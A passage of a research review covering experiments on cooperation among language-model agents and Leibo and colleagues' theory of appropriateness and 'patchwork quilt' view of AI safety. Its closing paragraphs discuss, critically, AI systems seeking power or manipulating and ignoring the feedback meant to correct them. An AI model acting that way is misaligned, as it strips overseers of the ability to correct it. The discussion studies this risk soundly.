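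It is also unclear how much of the failure was a failure to cooperate. Gemma 2 sometimes produced no meaningful output, and entrants complained that their agents said one thing and did another. The organisers used a language model to describe the agents' behaviour, and its judgements should also be treated with caution. In one haggling game, a merchant called Maeve said she had paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. Unless she was bluffing about what she had paid, both offers were at a loss, but the model's summary presented her flexibility as a strength and described the outcome as a "pragmatic agreement".

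The average of 0.426 is best read as the performance of 2024 agents using one small model. Researchers have since tested much stronger models in other games, but those results are not measured on the same scale.

### Stronger models among strangers

The closest successor is *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Leibo co-wrote. It tests eight recent language models in new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, two Melting Pot worlds. In the harvest world, apples regrow only while other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too greedily destroys its own orchard. Five agents played five rounds on the same map. They had to discover hidden rules, saw only their own rewards and could not talk to each other.

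The researchers first tested teams of five copies of one model. To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. The result is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 1 if a single agent does it all. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. For almost every model the number fell from round to round, as agents noticed that others were cleaning and left them to it. In the harvest world, every team eventually stripped the orchard, although Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer than the others did.

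A team of five copies of one model is the extreme case of resident mode. The researchers then mixed five different models, which is closer to visitor mode, and Claude's advantage disappeared. At the river, Claude kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". That was sensible when other models took too many, but the mixed team used up its apples as fast as teams of copies of the weaker models had. Guo and colleagues ran only three configurations of each world, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, the result supports the contest's main premise, that a model's results with its own copies do not reliably predict how it will do with others.

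A model can also fail by cooperating even when it does no good. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had to contribute to a common effort to avert a shared loss. The researchers paired them with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste. Every model still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. A benchmark that only counted cooperative acts would reward this, which is a good reason to include uncooperative partners, as the Concordia contest does.

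Other models cooperate too little. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time by default. Six of the nine models switched to full cooperation once the reported similarity between them and their partner passed a threshold between 60% and 80%. Together with the contribution experiment, this suggests that a model's cooperativeness depends on the game and on what the model is told about its partner, so a single score could not capture it.

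Strangers can fail to coordinate even when their interests agree completely. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp at no loss, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, using the lamp averages 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro used the lamp to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", each treating its own code as the natural one. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reliably removed the wall. Results for newer models were mixed. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players the same written principles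 for coordination helped, although real strangers may not share any.

The contest had no human co-players, though Smith and colleagues hope for agents that can cooperate with people too. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language-model agents in a conquest game where players make private, non-binding deals. People were less reliable partners. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the agents. Prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%.

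## Appropriateness, norms and lasting disagreement

Following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were two of the skills linked to lower scores in the Concordia contest. Most adults do both with little thought, as when they lower their voices in a library and frown at someone who doesn't. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain how people do this and what it means for AI systems. An action is appropriate when it fits what a community expects in a given context. Diaz co-wrote this paper and two of the other four listed in *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an online index of the series.

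### Acting by completing a pattern

The theory builds on the work of the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who described people as deciding what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo and colleagues turn these questions into a computational model by assuming that everyone has something like a large language model in their brain. They don't claim that people recite the questions to themselves, and they want readers to judge the model by its usefulness rather than as an account of how humans "really are".

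In the model, a memory stores past experience, and a "global workspace" holds whatever bears on the present decision. A prediction network, $p$, has learned from a culture's language what usually follows what. When something happens, the person recalls relevant memories into the workspace, and the network predicts what that person would do next. The prediction becomes the action:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid \phi(z_t)),$$

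where $z_t$ is the content of the workspace at time $t$, $\phi$ turns it into a prompt, and $a_t$ is an action drawn from the network's predictions.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also guide her whenever she came across an apple again.

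### How a habit becomes a norm

In this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people copy mainly because other people follow it. Leibo and colleagues define it with a thought experiment in which someone edits Alice's memories so that wherever she remembered people greeting each other with "hello", she remembers "duck duck duck" instead. If she is sensitive to convention, she will start saying "duck duck duck" too, and the more memories the editor changes, the more likely she is to do it.

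A sanction is an expression of approval or disapproval. Let $m$ be Alice's memory, and let $m'$ be the same memory plus a record of somebody disapproving of action $a$. In a situation $o$, she is sensitive to that sanction if

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m).$$

Nobody needs to have scolded Alice herself. People who complain to a friend about the president's conduct change the friend's idea of how presidents should behave without punishing the president, who will never hear the complaint. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward normally goes to the agent that acted.

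A norm exists when the sanctioning has become a convention among people who are mostly strangers. One person can change what is appropriate within a friendship, for instance by betraying it, but changing a norm takes many people acting together. Mathew and Boyd studied what the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who raid other groups for cattle, sanction. They told participants hypothetical stories about a warrior who contributed nothing to a fight. Participants were more willing to endorse penalties, such as refusing to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he lacked skill.

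The paper tries to explain five regularities. Appropriateness depends on context, its content is often arbitrary, people usually apply it automatically, it can change quickly, and communities back it with sanctions. Copying precedent explains arbitrary norms well, such as whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, over which religious dissenters once accepted persecution. It also fits sudden change. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25% of its members. Explaining sanctions is less of an achievement, since they are part of the definition of a norm. The paper's most testable predictions are that populations keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, but it presents both only as conjectures.

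### Norms people can and cannot put into words

An explicit norm is one a community can state in standard language, such as a law or a proverb. An implicit norm has no agreed wording, although people largely agree on what breaks it. Most people can tell when a stranger is standing too close, but they would give different answers if asked for the correct distance. The two kinds can conflict, as when a road sign sets a limit of 65 miles per hour but everybody expects drivers to do 75.

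Leibo and colleagues propose that the brain stores the two kinds of norm in different places. A new explicit norm starts in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, and affects behaviour only when the person recalls it. With enough repetition it passes into the neocortex, where it changes the prediction network and the person no longer needs to recall it. The difference is like that between putting an instruction in a language model's prompt and training the model to behave that way without the instruction.

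The evidence for this comes from other researchers' studies. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, may make sexual remarks to research staff, and one told a staff member that she was much less pretty than someone else. Such patients can still behave properly with effort, as one would expect if they had lost implicit norms but could still follow explicit ones. Another study found that during deep sleep the brain replays activity from learning a new rule. These findings fit the hypothesis, but the sleep and memory research concerns rules and facts in general, and applying it to social norms is still a guess.

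The distinction between implicit and explicit norms also offers an explanation of what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. People condemn somebody who cleans a toilet with the national flag in private, and continue to do so after they run out of reasons. The authors attribute this to an implicit norm overriding the explicit norm that harmless acts are permissible. They expect implicit norms to prevail mainly in private, because the threat of legal penalties can make explicit norms prevail in public.

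### Doing without rewards

Diaz's game-theoretic papers rely on rewards. In his 2022 game, the principal steers the other players by changing their rewards. The theory of appropriateness, however, does not use rewards. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people but deny that a theory of behaviour needs a single number for people to maximise.

They first argue that pattern completion can imitate reward maximisation. If the workspace contains a game's rules, the current position and the goal of scoring as many points as possible, a good enough network will continue with the best move. Their theory can therefore predict anything a reward theory predicts. They then argue that their theory is simpler, because both theories need a network full of common sense, but a reward theory also needs a reward function, which the modeller has to make up.

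Their best example is the origin of tastes. Someone who remembers many happy hours listening to 16th-century Mongolian folk music may conclude that they are the kind of person who likes it. Here the behaviour comes before the preference, whereas reward theories usually start from preferences. A reward theorist can add a second, slower process that shapes preferences, but the authors compare such repairs to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that kept an old model of the planets working.

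Simplicity is a weak basis for choosing between the theories, though. A network trained on a culture's writing already contains that culture's goals and tastes, so the modeller has only moved the assumptions about preferences into the training data. And if a strong enough network can imitate any reward theory, it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against the authors' theory. They concede that both approaches are general enough to fit all the facts, and that theirs suggests no immediate role for dopamine, a brain chemical whose function reward theories explain well.

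### One model behind two apps

To apply the theory to AI, Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same language model. A blue icon opens "Tech Support" and a red one opens "Comedy Writing Assistant". Either app could do the other's job, but the user indicates which norms apply by choosing an icon. A user who asks the comedy app about a broken router therefore has little reason to complain if it responds with a joke.

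Suppose the user asks each app for an insulting line about the router's manufacturer. The comedy assistant has to infer who will hear the joke and how far the user wants to go. A bland refusal would also be a failure, and the paper gives excessive caution as much weight as offensiveness. The support agent speaks for a company, so it has to infer what is wrong with the router and what an employee could properly say to a customer. It should probably decline to write the insult and fix the router.

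Several parties may correct each app. Users can adjust their own version by approving or disapproving of its replies, within limits that others set. The community or developer behind the app has more influence, so a group of comedy writers could allow swearing that the support company forbids. The firm that trained the underlying model can set limits for both apps, and governments can set standards for everyone.

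At present the owner makes most of these decisions. Even the people who rate answers during training may act more like jurors than voters, applying the company's written rules regardless of their own preferences. The authors recommend an ecosystem of specialised systems that communities can train on their own examples and keep correcting through everyday approval and disapproval.

In their account of how people form preferences, the authors describe a problem with learning from such feedback, which is that people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose two groups rank three options A, B, C and two others rank them C, B, A. A learner given only first choices will learn about A and C but never about B, the compromise. With the full rankings, every pair of options would tie, so B would remain a candidate. An AI system that learned from users' praise could miss compromises in the same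 way.

### Rationality as one norm among others

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets, Diaz and colleagues keep the main mechanism and apply it to reasoning. They call the theory "society-first" because it begins with adults who already share a culture. They accept that, as a result, it explains less about where culture came from or how children acquire it.

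The paper offers a new account of fast and slow thinking. Many psychologists explain these with two mental systems, one intuitive and one deliberate. Leibo and colleagues explain both with a single network that can produce a short or long chain of thought. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. A short chain gives the quick answer that the ball costs 10 cents. A longer chain includes the equation $x+(x+1)=1.10$ and leads to the correct answer, 5 cents. Remembering a string of digits at the same time keeps interrupting the long chain but hardly affects the short one.

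Longer thinking can also make an answer worse. In experiments by Kahan and colleagues, people read tables of results on topics such as gun control. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but at a lower rate, 67% against 80%. People may get such sums wrong when the right answer conflicts with their politics, and skill with numbers can make it easier to explain the answer away. In the theory, an implicit norm tied to a person's political identity steers the whole chain of thought. The chain of thought used to illustrate this was invented for the paper, so it shows how the theory could explain the results but doesn't test the theory.

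The 2026 paper's boldest claim is that rational choice is itself a norm. Listing one's options, estimating their consequences and picking the best is a procedure that some communities teach and enforce. Economists, for example, can expect a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility to be rejected. The 2024 paper already treated standards of evidence and argument as norms, but the 2026 paper makes this idea its main argument against reward theories. It also claims that implicit norms generally override explicit ones, without the earlier restriction to private behaviour.

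The paper reports no new experiment, so its case depends on reinterpreting earlier studies. In perhaps the most striking of these, expert bow makers among Hadza hunters did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can make excellent tools without working out the physics. It counts against theories in which people plan from an accurate model of the world, but not against all reward theories, since in some of those, as the authors note elsewhere, people repeat what was rewarded before.

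### The patchwork quilt

If standards of reasoning differ between communities, better reasoning may not lead everyone to the same values. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), with Diaz as fifth author, bases an approach to AI safety on this possibility. In his summary, Diaz writes that AI safety and alignment should focus on how people deal with "irresoluble disagreements" and on the mechanisms that keep these from turning into conflict. The paper criticises the rationalist tradition of LessWrong, an online forum where it also appeared as a post.

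The authors reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of values. Their main example is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky imagined religious fundamentalists and an atheist, each able to build such an AI first, persuading one another not to impose their own values on it.

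Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Replacing that postulate produces a different but consistent geometry, and they think dropping convergence likewise produces a different but consistent theory of AI safety. The comparison is imperfect because whether people would converge is partly a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues agree that researchers should study it empirically, and they cite evidence that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think.

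They take an alternative from Richard Rorty, an American philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, which judges ideas by how well they serve people rather than by whether they mirror reality. Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". In their version, the patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are laws, courts, customs and habits of compromise. Members of a legislature can oppose each other on almost everything and still pass laws if they keep to its rules. The losers in a court case may comply because they accept the court's authority, or only because the state would force them to.

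On this view, an AI system fails when it behaves wrongly for its setting, not when it departs from a single set of human values. The authors propose four principles:

- *Contextual grounding* gives a system the information people use to judge a situation, such as the region, the roles of those present, the time of day and local holidays.
- *Community customisation* lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider social limits.
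- *Continual adaptation* replaces one-off training with learning from ongoing approval and disapproval.
- *Polycentric governance* divides authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single body decides everything.

The first principle puts privacy at risk because much of that information is personal. The paper suggests processing data on the user's own device, using secure hardware, and setting clear rules on data use.

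### Objections to the quilt

If a community's norms are unjust, a system that adapts to them faithfully could help enforce them. Leibo and colleagues admitted in 2024 that appropriate does not mean good. They cite slavery, which many societies once thought appropriate, and research showing that unrewarding chores at work fall disproportionately on women. They answer that norms change, through social movements and legal reform among other things. The quilt paper adds that customisation must respect "broader societal constraints". But somebody has to write those constraints, and they don't help when the wider society is unjust. A system that learns from disapproval will also learn most from people who feel free to express it, and those harmed by a norm may not be among them.

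Some prohibitions also look universal. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children everywhere come to see harm and inequality as wrong in a way that breaches of etiquette are not. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues left this open and allowed that societies might need certain norms to survive. In the quilt paper, they say that cross-cultural data have refuted Turiel's model, and they describe the condemnation of war crimes as widely held but historically contingent. They may still need some common ground, because they want the company behind a base model to keep "fundamental safety guardrails" for every community, and those guardrails will have to contain something that nearly everyone can accept.

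Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks, can reply that lasting disagreement proves very little. The axiom describes what people would believe under ideal conditions, and nobody has reasoned under those conditions. The evidence that education and information fail to end disputes comes from real, biased people. The authors have no proof that convergence is impossible, but their argument doesn't depend on one. They argue that the search for a single true set of values invites coercion and distracts from living together. A realist could accept much of that, since societies have to decide how AI should behave long before everyone agrees. The authors' further claim, that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as manners, is harder to accept, and it also applies to their own appeals to evidence. They also rely on a distinction between disputes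 that better information could settle and disputes over values, which is hard to draw without some shared standard of evidence.

The most serious worry for AI safety is a very capable system with aims of its own. Courts and social disapproval work on people who care what others think, or whom others can overpower. In 2024 the authors argued that early fears about misunderstood goals had become outdated, because language models understand common-sense limits that nobody spelled out. That is partly right, but a system can understand a limit and still cross it. In the quilt paper they accept that AI systems may seek power, and treat this as part of the wider problem of power concentrating in any person, machine or alliance. They would put more effort into institutions that can check any of these, and less into perfecting each system's motives.

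That strategy depends on the institutions staying stronger than whatever they check. The authors ask what happens if an AI system can manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. They call for decentralised feedback that becomes stronger under attack, but they don't describe how to build it. Their conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms is of limited help here, because it assumes that the newcomer recognises disapproval and completes patterns in much the same way as everyone else, and a powerful system with aims of its own might not.
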